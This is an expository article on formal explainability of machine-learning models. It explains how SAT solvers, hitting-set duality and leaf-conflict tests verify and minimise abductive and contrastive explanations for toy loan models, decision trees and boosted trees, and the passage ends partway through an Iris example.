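# Checking explanations of machine learning models with SAT solvers

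## How a SAT solver checks an explanation

Formal explainability is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence in which an explanation of a prediction is a logical claim that a program can prove or refute. The claim is usually that a few features of the input determine the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor. If the explanation is correct, the model approves every applicant who has both, so a single rejected applicant who has both would refute it.

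The most widely used explanation tools, such as LIME, SHAP and Anchor, build an explanation from the model's predictions on a sample of inputs, so they do not test claims of this kind over all inputs. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the formal approach, objects that the results can be logically unsound, and mentions an explanation that fits a declined loan application and an approved one equally well. The formal approach requires translating the model itself into logic, after which a general-purpose solver does the reasoning.

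### Classifiers, clauses and solvers

A classifier is a function κ that maps every possible input to one of a finite set of classes. An input consists of one value for each of m features, numbered 1 to m. The feature space is the set of all possible inputs. An instance is the input v whose prediction c = κ(v) needs explaining.

A loan model with three yes-or-no features can illustrate the whole method. Feature 1 is a steady income, feature 2 is a guarantor and feature 3 is collateral. The model approves the loan (class 1) exactly when x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) holds. It approves three of the eight possible applicants: (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The instance to explain is (1,1,1), the applicant with all three features.

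A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using the connectives NOT (¬), AND (∧) and OR (∨). A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is an OR of literals, such as ¬x₁ ∨ x₃. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of clauses and either finds values for the variables that make every clause true or proves that no such values exist. Modern solvers try values, and whenever an attempt leads to a contradiction, they add a clause that keeps the search from repeating the same mistake. Marques-Silva reports that they routinely solve formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

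A SAT solver takes a list of clauses as input, so the first step is to translate the model into clauses. This translation is called the encoding. The standard method gives each intermediate result its own variable. For the loan model, let y stand for x₂ ∨ x₃ and let z stand for x₁ ∧ y, so z is the prediction. The clauses (¬y ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), (y ∨ ¬x₂) and (y ∨ ¬x₃) force y to equal x₂ ∨ x₃, and the clauses (¬z ∨ x₁), (¬z ∨ y) and (z ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬y) force z to equal x₁ ∧ y.

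Marques-Silva's invited talk *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026) states the condition such an encoding must meet. For every input, at least one setting of the extra variables must satisfy the clauses when the output variable equals the model's prediction, and no setting may satisfy them when the output variable has a different value. Every satisfying assignment then describes a possible input and the model's prediction for it.

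### From a claim to a formula

A candidate explanation is a set X of features, fixed at the instance's values. It is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on those features gets the same prediction:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

Trying the inputs one by one is hopeless for a model of any size. With fifty yes-or-no features, a candidate that fixes ten of them leaves 2⁴⁰ inputs to try, about a trillion. The solver works on the negation of the claim instead:

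∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

The solver therefore receives a formula that combines the model's encoding, the fixed feature values and the condition that the prediction differs from c. If the solver proves this formula unsatisfiable, the feature space contains no exception and the candidate is sufficient. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns an assignment containing a counterexample, an input that agrees with the candidate but gets a different prediction.

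The loan model is so small that one can do without the extra variables y and z. "The prediction is not 1" means ¬(x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)), and this works out to two clauses:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃)

According to the candidate explanation {2,3}, having a guarantor and collateral is enough for the model to approve the loan. Fixing these two features adds the one-literal clauses x₂ and x₃. The clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ then forces x₁ to be false, which satisfies the remaining clauses, and the solver returns (0,1,1). This applicant has a guarantor and collateral but no steady income, and the model declines the loan. The explanation is therefore false, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that input.

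For the candidate {1,2}, the added clauses are x₁ and x₂, which contradict ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a steady income and a guarantor are enough to determine the prediction. This result covers only two applicants, (1,1,1) and (1,1,0), but in the model with fifty features the same kind of result would cover all trillion applicants.

The solver's result applies to the model only if the formula encodes the model faithfully. The check also covers the whole feature space, including combinations of values that never occur. Suppose that in practice nobody will act as guarantor for an applicant without a steady income. Then (0,1,1) describes no real applicant. Adding the clause ¬x₂ ∨ x₁ excludes it and makes {2} alone sufficient. The 2022 survey lists such input constraints among the field's open lines of research. The example suggests that they matter because a solver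 without them can reject a shorter explanation based on an input that cannot arise.

### Removing redundant features

The candidate {1,2,3} also passes the check. It would pass for any model, because fixing every feature leaves only the instance itself. It is useless as an explanation because it just repeats the input, and feature 3 is redundant, since {1,2} is already sufficient.

Researchers therefore look for an abductive explanation, or AXp, which is a sufficient set of features from which none can be dropped without making the set insufficient. The approved applicant has two AXps, {1,2} and {1,3}.

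A contrastive explanation, or CXp, goes with the opposite question: why not some other prediction? It is a minimal set Y of features whose values, if freed, allow the prediction to change while all the others stay as they were:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

Freeing feature 1 allows (0,1,1), which the model classifies as a refusal, so {1} is a CXp. Freeing feature 2 alone cannot change the prediction while the collateral is present, and neither can freeing feature 3 alone while the guarantor is present. Freeing both allows (1,0,0), which is also a refusal, so {2,3} is the other CXp. The check uses the same formula as the sufficiency check, with the features outside the freed set Y fixed. Freeing Y can change the prediction exactly when those fixed features are not sufficient. The counterexample that refuted {2,3} as an explanation therefore also proves that {1} is contrastive.

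Proving that a candidate explanation is minimal doesn't require checking every subset of its features, of which there are more than a million when it has twenty features. This is because sufficiency is monotone. Fixing one more feature can only remove inputs from the group that must share the prediction, so if the group had no exceptions before, it has none afterward. Every set that contains a sufficient set is therefore sufficient, and it follows that every subset of an insufficient set is insufficient.

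So it is enough to try removing one feature at a time. If the candidate fails no matter which feature is removed, all its smaller subsets fail too, because each is contained in a set that has already failed. A candidate with twenty features therefore needs twenty further checks. For {1,2}, the two checks are on {2}, which fails at (0,1,1), and on {1}, which fails at (1,0,0), so {1,2} is an AXp. This shortcut depends on requiring explanations to hold without exception. As Marques-Silva notes in the 2026 talk, monotonicity is lost once an explanation only has to hold with some probability.

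Monotonicity also gives a simple procedure for turning any sufficient set into an AXp, the deletion algorithm. It goes through the features one at a time and checks whether the set is still sufficient without the feature at hand. If it is, the feature goes for good; if not, it stays for good. Starting from {1,2,3}, the run looks like this:

| Current set | Feature to remove | Solver's answer | Decision |
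|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 1 | satisfiable, with (0,1,1) | keep 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | unsatisfiable | drop 2 |
| {1,3} | 3 | satisfiable, with (1,0,0) | keep 3 |

The result is {1,3}, after one solver call per feature. Removing feature 2 does not require testing feature 1 again. The candidate {2,3}, which leaves out feature 1, had already failed, so its subset {3} must fail too.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it had tried feature 3 before feature 2, it would have ended at {1,2}. A user can therefore put the features they least want in an explanation first. The algorithm can also start from any sufficient set of features, so it can trim an explanation produced by another method. The idea is much older than its use on classifiers. The 2022 survey traces it to work by Leslie Valiant and names several alternatives, including QuickXplain and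 Progression. None of these algorithms guarantees the smallest explanation. An AXp contains no redundant features, but another AXp of the same instance may be smaller, and finding the smallest is harder.

### Hitting sets and minimal unsatisfiable subsets

The loan applicant's AXps are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the CXps are {1} and {2,3}. Every AXp shares a feature with every CXp. Both AXps share feature 1 with {1}. {1,2} shares feature 2 with {2,3}, and {1,3} shares feature 3 with {2,3}.

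A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave some set unhit. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the pattern holds for any instance. The AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. Their proof relies on Raymond Reiter's theorem from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems.

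There is also a direct proof. If a set X of fixed features contains no feature from some CXp, then all the features in that CXp are free to vary, so the prediction can change and X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, there is a counterexample that differs from the instance only on features outside X. Freeing those features allows the prediction to change, so they include a CXp, and X contains none of its features. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every CXp, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that hit every CXp.

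The theorem is useful because CXps are often easier to find than AXps. A program can collect CXps and then compute AXps as their hitting sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes this as often more efficient than a direct search for an explanation of minimum size. Ignatiev and colleagues stress that the duality also let them list the AXps of an instance one after another with solver calls, whereas earlier solver-based algorithms returned only one.

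A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp of the instance. Each feature in a minimal hitting set is needed to hit some member of the collection, so a feature that occurs in some AXp also occurs in some CXp, and vice versa, which means relevance can be defined with either kind of explanation. For the applicant with everything, all three features are relevant. For the applicant (1,1,0), who has no collateral, the only AXp is {1,2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Relevance can therefore change from one applicant to the next under the same model.

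People who work on SAT solvers knew this structure before anyone applied it to classifiers. They split an unsatisfiable formula into hard clauses, which they must keep, and soft clauses, which they may remove. In the loan example, the hard clauses are (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃), which together encode the condition that the prediction differs. The soft clauses are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the values of the instance. The five clauses cannot all be true at once.

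A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones but no longer does so if any clause is removed from the set. The two here, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, are the AXps. A minimal correction subset is a set of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, while removing only some of them does not. The two here, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, are the CXps. Marques-Silva uses the same five clauses to introduce both notions in the 2022 survey, before discussing classifiers. These subsets match the explanations exactly for any model with a suitable encoding, so a program that explains predictions can use existing algorithms for extracting and listing minimal unsatisfiable subsets with little change.

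### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how much effort they take to answer in the worst case. The questions about explanations fall into the following classes if the model's prediction on a single input is quick to compute.

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time. "Does this candidate have a counterexample?" is one of them, and the counterexample is the certificate.
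- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate, so "Is this candidate sufficient?" belongs here.
- DP contains the questions that join an NP question and a coNP question with AND. "Is this candidate an AXp?" has this form: the candidate must be sufficient, and each single removal must admit a counterexample.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes above NP and coNP, includes questions of the form "Is there a choice such that, for all inputs, something holds?" An example is "Is there a sufficient set with at most five features?"

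Membership in a complexity class gives only an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also a member. Satisfiability is complete for NP, and deciding whether a set of clauses is a minimal unsatisfiable subset is complete for DP. Questions about explanations can be far easier for particular kinds of model. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) covers an extreme case, a classifier written out as a full truth table, for which polynomial-time algorithms compute explanations and decide relevance. However, the table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no feature, so a running time polynomial in the table's size can still be exponential in the number of features.

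An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, but it can still be tractable on the cases that arise in practice, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) compares SAT solvers to the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely does in practice. He is not a neutral party, since he helped develop the techniques that made SAT solvers fast in the 1990s, but the record of solvers in other fields supports him. Whether solvers are fast enough to check explanations is still an empirical question that has to be tested for each kind of model. Vidal and Ferry acknowledge in the same talk that, for neural networks, there has been no observable improvement on plain AXps since the first experiments.

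### Two origins

Two papers introduced the idea within a year of each other. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features and answer "yes" above a threshold. They compiled the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that tests the features in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no", and computed explanations from the diagram instead of calling a solver for each question. They named these PI-explanations, after prime implicants in logic. A prime implicant of a formula is an AND of literals that guarantees the formula is true, but no longer does so if any literal is dropped.

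One of their examples is a small classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. A student with all four gets in, and this decision has three PI-explanations of differing length: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and grades, first application and exam. Their table of predictions also shows the duality. Losing any one feature does not change the decision, but losing any two does, unless they are first-time status and the exam, because the student then still has work experience and grades.

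The larger case was a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its compiled diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican, the method found 30 explanations. The two shortest contained nine votes each, so even the shortest explanation can include more than half of the input.

Once a diagram exists, many questions about the classifier take little computation to answer, but building the diagram is hard. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest of the family, into such a diagram is NP-hard, and the known bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features.

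In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018, final version 2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva objected to compilation because of that growth and because the approach was restricted to one family of classifiers. Their method leaves the model as a set of constraints and calls a solver each time it has to check whether a candidate is sufficient. The paper gives the deletion algorithm, which makes one call per feature, and a second algorithm that finds the smallest explanation. It also reports experiments on neural networks. The word "abductive" comes from abduction, which is reasoning that looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the feature values.

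The two definitions pick out the same sets, and Marques-Silva describes the proposals as independent. Compilation may take an enormous amount of computation to build the diagram but then answers each question quickly, while the solver approach needs no diagram but runs a new computation for every question. In the 2026 talk, he argues that compiling complex models scales badly, but work on compilation continues, and *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) offers a new method for classifiers with more than two classes. The same paper traces the different names for this kind of explanation. "PI-explanation" came first, many authors write "sufficient reason", and "abductive explanation" is the term used in solver-based work.

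## Decision trees and the checks that need no solver

In a decision tree, each inner node tests one feature, each branch stands for one outcome of the test, and each leaf carries a class. An input starts at the root and follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf. The conditions along the way form its path. Users usually read this path as the explanation of the prediction, which is much of the reason trees are considered interpretable. The features on the path are a sufficient set, because every input that meets the path's conditions ends at the same leaf. Some of these features may be redundant, and for a single tree, a program can find the redundant ones without a SAT solver.

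### The leaf-conflict test

The loan model can be written as a decision tree with three tests. The root tests for a steady income, and applicants without one reach a leaf marked "refuse". The second test checks whether the others have a guarantor. Applicants with a guarantor get the loan, and those without one get it only if they have collateral. The tree therefore has two "refuse" leaves, one reached when x₁ = 0 and the other when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0.

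For the applicant (1,1,1), a counterexample to the candidate {1,2} would be an applicant who has a steady income and a guarantor but reaches a refusing leaf. None exists, because the short path to refusal requires x₁ = 0 and the long one requires x₂ = 0, so {1,2} is sufficient. The candidate {2,3} is not sufficient. It also rules out the long path, but it leaves x₁ free, and (0,1,1) takes the short path to refusal.

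The same reasoning works for any tree. A candidate is sufficient exactly when it conflicts with every leaf of another class, meaning that at least one of its fixed values violates a condition on the path to that leaf. No input that agrees with the candidate can then reach any of those leaves. If the candidate doesn't conflict with one of them, keeping the fixed values and choosing the free ones to satisfy the conditions on its path gives a counterexample. The argument assumes that every leaf can be reached by some input.

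A program can run this test in one pass over the tree. It follows only the branch that matches the instance at nodes that test a fixed feature, and every branch at nodes that test a free feature. If it reaches a leaf of another class, the candidate fails, and the path to that leaf describes a counterexample. When a path tests the same free feature more than once, the program must also track which values are still possible. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, combined such passes with the deletion algorithm. One pass per feature is enough to turn a path into an AXp, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree.

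A SAT solver could do the same job with a simple encoding. *PyXAI*, a set of slides by Audemard, Marquis and colleagues (2026) on a formal explainer for tree-based models, illustrates it with a small example. Each leaf of class 0 becomes one clause, which requires the input to violate at least one condition on the path to that leaf. An input that satisfies all these clauses reaches no leaf of class 0, so it belongs to class 1. But using a solver has no advantage here. Izza and colleagues used the SAT solver Glucose to validate their results, and it was generally at least ten times slower than their own algorithm.

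### Redundant features on a path

The function x₁ OR x₂ gives the smallest example of a redundant path. Its tree tests x₁ first. If x₁ = 1, the class is 1, and otherwise the class is the value of x₂. The input (0,1) follows the path x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and gets class 1. The only leaf of class 0 requires both features to be 0. The value x₂ = 1 rules out that leaf and x₁ = 0 does not, so {2} is sufficient and feature 1 is redundant. A user who reads the whole path could easily take x₁ = 0 for part of the reason, although x₁ = 1 would have led to the same class.

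Redundancy can make up most of a path. Izza and colleagues consider the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) and the tree that a standard learner builds for it. The input (1,0,1,1) follows a path with four conditions to a leaf of class 1. The tree has four leaves of class 0:

| Conditions on the path to the leaf | Features on which (1,0,1,1) conflicts |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 1, 3 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 1, 4 |
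| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 4 |

Because of the last two rows, every sufficient set must contain features 3 and 4. These two features also conflict with the leaves in the first two rows, so {3,4} is the only AXp and half of the path is redundant. Adding more pairs of features to the function can make the path arbitrarily long, while the AXp still has two features.

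Removing any node from this tree would reduce its accuracy, so this is not a sign of careless training. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in the longer journal paper *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved a stronger result for the OR of m features. Whatever order a learner tests the features in, an exact tree has a path that tests all m and ends in class 1 only because the last one is 1. The AXp for that path has a single feature. The redundancy arises because every path includes the test at the root, even when a later test alone determines the class.

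Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is in practice by training trees on 80 public datasets with two tools. They limited Interpretable AI (IAI), which searches for optimal trees, to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) had no depth limit and usually grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees contained redundant features. The results varied widely between datasets, as this selection shows. "Inputs" is the share of the feature space covered by paths with redundant features.

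| Dataset | Features | IAI paths | Redundant | Inputs | ITI paths | Redundant | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 22 | 86% | 89% | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| kr-vs-kp | 36 | 25 | 80% | 75% | 34 | 79% | 43% |
| adult | 12 | 42 | 33% | 25% | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| spambase | 57 | 32 | 37% | 12% | 72 | 76% | 98% |
| pendigits | 16 | 61 | 0% | 0% | 469 | 25% | 86% |
| letter | 16 | 64 | 1% | 0% | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |

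Depth alone does not explain the differences. The ITI tree for the letter dataset is 46 levels deep, yet only 6% of its paths are redundant. The share of paths that are redundant can differ from the share of inputs that follow them, because short paths cover many more inputs than long ones. In the ITI tree for pendigits, a quarter of the paths are redundant, but 86% of all possible inputs follow one of them. That figure counts every combination of feature values equally, so the share among real cases may differ.

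Trees optimised for small size also contain redundant paths. In the published examples of optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path in such a tree tests five features, although x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 alone settle the prediction. The paper confirms this by listing all eight settings of the other three features. Izza and colleagues also found redundant paths in most of the example trees they checked from textbooks and surveys.

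The authors conclude that trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They give the example of an unnecessary condition that distracts a physician from the symptoms that matter. The point about length is fair, but a redundant path is still a correct explanation. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva goes further and says that proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones, such as Cynthia Rudin's, have been "largely discredited". The redundancy results alone do not support that verdict, because redundancy can be removed quickly. Training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from its paths took 0.06 seconds with a Perl program on a laptop. For ITI the average was 0.29 seconds and the maximum 5.4. Audemard and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact, calling trees "computationally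 intelligible" because so many questions about them have fast algorithms.

To exclude combinations of feature values that never occur, Izza and colleagues restate the one-pass test as a Horn formula, in which every clause has at most one literal without a negation. Programs can decide such formulas in linear time. The formula has one variable per feature, which is true if the feature is free, and one per node, which, if true, requires that no leaf of another class be reachable from that node. The root's variable must be true. If a node's variable is true, the variable of the child that the instance's value leads to must also be true, as must those of the other children if the tested feature is free. The variable of a leaf of another class must be false. Rules about impossible inputs can be added without making the formula harder to solve, provided that they are Horn clauses too.

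### Listing every explanation

Each leaf of another class has a conflict set, which contains the features on which the instance conflicts with the path to that leaf. All of these features must change for an input to reach the leaf, and no others need to. The CXps are therefore the conflict sets that do not contain another conflict set. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), the two refusing leaves give {1} and {2,3}, and both are CXps. A tree never has more CXps for an instance than it has leaves of other classes, and a program can list them all in polynomial time and pick out the smallest.

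The applicant has two AXps, {1,2} and {1,3}. The second includes collateral, which is not on the applicant's path because the tree tests for collateral only when there is no guarantor. Izza and colleagues call such explanations path-unrestricted. Both AXps may be useful to a user who wants to understand this applicant, but one who wants to understand the tree may prefer explanations that keep to the path. For these, the journal paper uses the conditions on the path instead of the instance's exact values. With a numerical feature, a condition such as "the value is at most 10" covers many more inputs than "the value is 0", and the tree supports both.

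Listing the AXps is harder than listing the CXps because there can be exponentially many. A SAT solver helps here, although it has no reasoning to do about the tree itself. The formula has a variable pᵢ for each feature, which is true if the explanation includes that feature, and one clause for each CXp. For the loan applicant it starts as:

(p₁) ∧ (p₂ ∨ p₃)

Suppose the solver returns an assignment with all three variables true. The set {1,2,3} hits both CXps, so it is sufficient, and the deletion algorithm trims it to {1,3}. The program records this AXp and adds the clause ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₃, which rules out every set containing {1,3}. The next call yields {1,2}, which the program excludes in the same way with ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂. On the third call, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that the list is complete. Izza and colleagues need one solver call per AXp in this way. They cite evidence that SAT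 solvers do better in practice than algorithms with better worst-case guarantees.

### The smallest explanation of a tree

Finding one AXp is easy for a tree, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit this result to Barceló and colleagues, whose 2020 paper was one of the earliest studies of how hard explanations are to compute for different models. Finding the smallest CXp takes only polynomial time, as the tree's list of leaves suggests.

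A short construction makes the hardness plausible. Finding the smallest hitting set of a collection of sets is NP-hard, and any such collection can be encoded in a decision tree. Let the sets be E₁ to Eₖ, and give the tree an extra feature sⱼ for each set Eⱼ. The tree tests s₁, s₂ and so on in order. At the first sⱼ with value 1, it tests the features in Eⱼ one after another and assigns class 0 only if all of them are 0. All other inputs get class 1.

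The instance to be explained has every sⱼ equal to 0 and every other feature equal to 1. It conflicts with the class-0 leaf below sⱼ on exactly sⱼ and the features in Eⱼ. A sufficient set may use sⱼ to block that leaf, but sⱼ blocks no other leaf, so any feature from Eⱼ can replace it. The smallest AXp therefore has the same size as the smallest hitting set of the original collection. A fast program for finding the smallest AXp would also solve the hitting-set problem quickly.

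With the same tree, a single instance can have more than a million AXps. If there are 20 sets with one feature each, all different, the tree has only 40 tests. For each leaf of class 0, an AXp can use either of two features, which gives 2²⁰ AXps.

Even so, trees are easier than most models. Bassan and colleagues report that, for a neural network, deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For a tree, the problem is in NP because the leaf-conflict test can verify a proposed set quickly. A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the required clauses and as many optional ones as possible, can therefore search for the smallest AXp directly. The encoding has one required clause for each CXp and one optional clause for each feature, satisfied when that feature is left out.

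### Query languages and answer-set programs

So far, each kind of question about a tree has needed its own algorithm. Arenas, Barceló, Subercaseaux and colleagues proposed a general language instead, in which users write the question as a logical formula. They introduced FOIL in 2021 and followed it with a version for trees in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2024). The variables in a FOIL query stand for partial inputs, in which some features have values and others are open. The statement x ⊆ y means that y keeps all the values in x and may add more. Pos(y) means that y is a complete input of the positive class. If Full(y) says that y has no open features, the query for whether x is sufficient for the positive class is:

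∀y: (x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y)

The user asks for an AXp by adding the condition that no smaller part of x has the same property. Asking for a short explanation requires a way to compare sizes.

Finding an x such that a condition holds for all y is normally too hard for a single SAT call. On a tree, the leaf-conflict test can replace the inner "for all" with a list of clauses, which is built by enumerating the leaves rather than the inputs. For example, suppose we want to know whether the loan applicant has a sufficient set with at most two features. The clauses (p₁) and (p₂ ∨ p₃) express sufficiency, and the clause (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) limits the size. The solver can satisfy all three by setting p₁ and p₂ to true and p₃ to false, which gives the set {1,2}.

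Answer-set programming offers another way to state such questions. A programmer writes logical rules, and a solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them. In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) wrote the sufficiency question for a single tree in about ten lines. The program chooses a set of conditions to free and applies the leaf-conflict test to that choice. It follows both branches at each freed condition, collects the classes of the leaves it reaches, and rejects the choice if both classes appear. Another line makes the solver free as many conditions as it can, and the ones that stay fixed form the explanation.

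One of the paper's example trees tests x₁ ≤ 2 at the root, then x₂ ≤ 3 on one side and x₃ ≤ 1 on the other. For an input that meets the first two conditions but not the third, the solver frees the third, which leaves x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 3 as the explanation. To get a contrastive explanation, the programmer only has to require that both classes appear and have the solver prefer to free few conditions. This flexibility is the paper's main argument for the approach.

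The experiments by Takemura and colleagues give no reason to prefer their method to PyXAI for single trees. They compared the two on 20 datasets, with 100 test inputs from each, trees of depth six at most and a limit of 100 seconds per input. Both tools finished every case, whether finding one explanation or all of them. However, the trees were small, with at most 64 leaves, and the comparison reports completion rates rather than solving times, so it doesn't show which tool is faster. On random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the class, Takemura and colleagues obtained one sufficient explanation for 57.7% of the inputs, while PyXAI found one for all of them. They attribute much of the difficulty to memory use, which grows exponentially when the solver writes out every instance of the rules.

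### Other models with a quick check

The deletion algorithm finds one AXp in polynomial time for any model with a polynomial-time sufficiency check. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva lists the papers that showed this for various models. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues covered naive Bayes and other linear classifiers in 2020 and monotone classifiers in 2021. Huang, Izza and colleagues covered d-DNNF circuits in 2022. These are circuits of AND and OR gates in which the inputs of an AND gate share no variables and no two inputs of an OR gate are ever true together.

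| Model | Why the sufficiency check is quick | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | One pass finds any leaf of another class without a conflict | Izza and colleagues |
| Linear classifier | The score is a sum, so each free feature can take its worst value independently of the others | Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) |
| Naive Bayes | The logarithm of the odds between two classes is a sum with one term per feature, as in a linear classifier | Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) |
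| Monotone classifier | Raising a feature never lowers the class, so it is enough to try all free features at their lowest values and then at their highest | Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) |
| d-DNNF circuit | One pass counts the inputs of each class that agree with the candidate, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates | Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) |

For a linear classifier with two classes, even the smallest AXp is easy to find. Freeing a feature can move the score towards the other class by at most a fixed amount. A program frees the features with the smallest amounts first and stops before the total could change the prediction. A tree has no such fixed amounts, because the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free.

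Audemard and colleagues list random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and decision lists among the models for which computing even one AXp is NP-hard. They find the result for decision lists somewhat surprising. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules with a default class, and the first rule that applies decides the class. It can encode any SAT problem, even though it looks as simple as a tree. The encoding has one rule per clause, which assigns class 1 if every literal in the clause is false, and uses class 0 as the default. An input reaches the default exactly when it satisfies every clause, so checking that all inputs get class 1 amounts to proving the formula unsatisfiable. A path in a tree lists everything an input must satisfy to reach a leaf, whereas an input can avoid each earlier rule in a decision list in several ways, and the solver has to find a consistent combination.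 The votes of a random forest create a similar problem, and deciding whether a candidate is an AXp of a forest is DP-complete.

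## Boosted trees that decide by weighted scores

A boosted-tree model is a collection of small decision trees trained one after another, each compensating for errors of the earlier ones. Every tree belongs to one class, and its leaves hold real numbers instead of class labels. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, the model adds up the numbers for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest total. In a random forest with majority voting, every tree has one vote. A SAT solver can count these votes with a moderate number of clauses, but comparing sums of real numbers is much harder for it.

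Boosted trees are also at least as hard to explain as majority-vote forests. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any such forest into boosted trees. The conversion copies each tree once per class and gives a leaf the weight 1 if it votes for that class and 0 otherwise. The boosted trees are only polynomially larger than the forest, so deciding whether a candidate is an AXp is DP-complete for boosted trees too.

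### A model with six trees

Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, illustrate their method with a model that XGBoost, a widely used training program, built from the Iris dataset. The model classifies a flower as Setosa, Versicolor or Virginica from the length and width of its sepals and petals. It has two trees per class:

| Class | Conditions on the path | First tree | Second tree |
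|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | petal length < 2.45 | 0.42762 | 0.29522 |
| Setosa | petal length ≥ 2.45 | −0.21853 | −0.19674 |
| Versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7 | 0.36131 | – |
| Versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal width ≥ 1.7 | −0.18947 | – |
| Versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal length < 4.85 | – | 0.27994 |
| Versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal length ≥ 4.85 | – | −0.11330 |
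| Versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | −0.21356 | −0.18999 |
| Versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | −0.03830 | −0.02829 |
| Virginica | petal length < 4.75 | −0.21869 | −0.19776 |
| Virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | 0.08182 | 0.08067 |
| Virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.42282 | 0.30170 |

The instance is a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Setosa scores 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284, Versicolor −0.40355 and Virginica −0.41645, so the model predicts Setosa.

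Now suppose only the petal length stays at 1.4. Setosa's score remains 0.72284, because its trees test only petal length. Virginica's score remains −0.41645. Versicolor's score is highest with a narrow sepal and a narrow petal, which give it 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125. This is less than Setosa's score, so {petal length} is sufficient.

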